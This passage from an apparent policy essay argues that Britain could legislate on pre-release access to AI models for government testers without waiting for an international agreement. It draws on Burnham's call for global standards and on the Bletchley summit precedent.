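Only an agreement that includes the United States could settle this part of the dispute. This is the best argument for Burnham's approach, but such an agreement is unlikely. In September he told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", a few hours after President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. *Burnham urged to back international call for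 tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that month that Britain itself had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before release.

Principles alone would also add little. At Bletchley in 2023, the American government endorsed cooperation on testing before release, but it still asked companies to hold models back from the British. A Manchester Compact would have to be more specific, for instance by requiring each government to let its allies' testers start at the same time as its own. Leaders are not due to agree it until November 2027, and Anthropic released at least four major models between April and September 2026 alone.

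Most of the disputes in the table don't depend on Washington, so Britain need not wait for the G20 before legislating on them. A narrow act could require access for a fixed period, a written reply to serious findings and a public list of refusals. Companies would have to do little more than they have done at their most cooperative, so they would be less likely to leave the British market over it.
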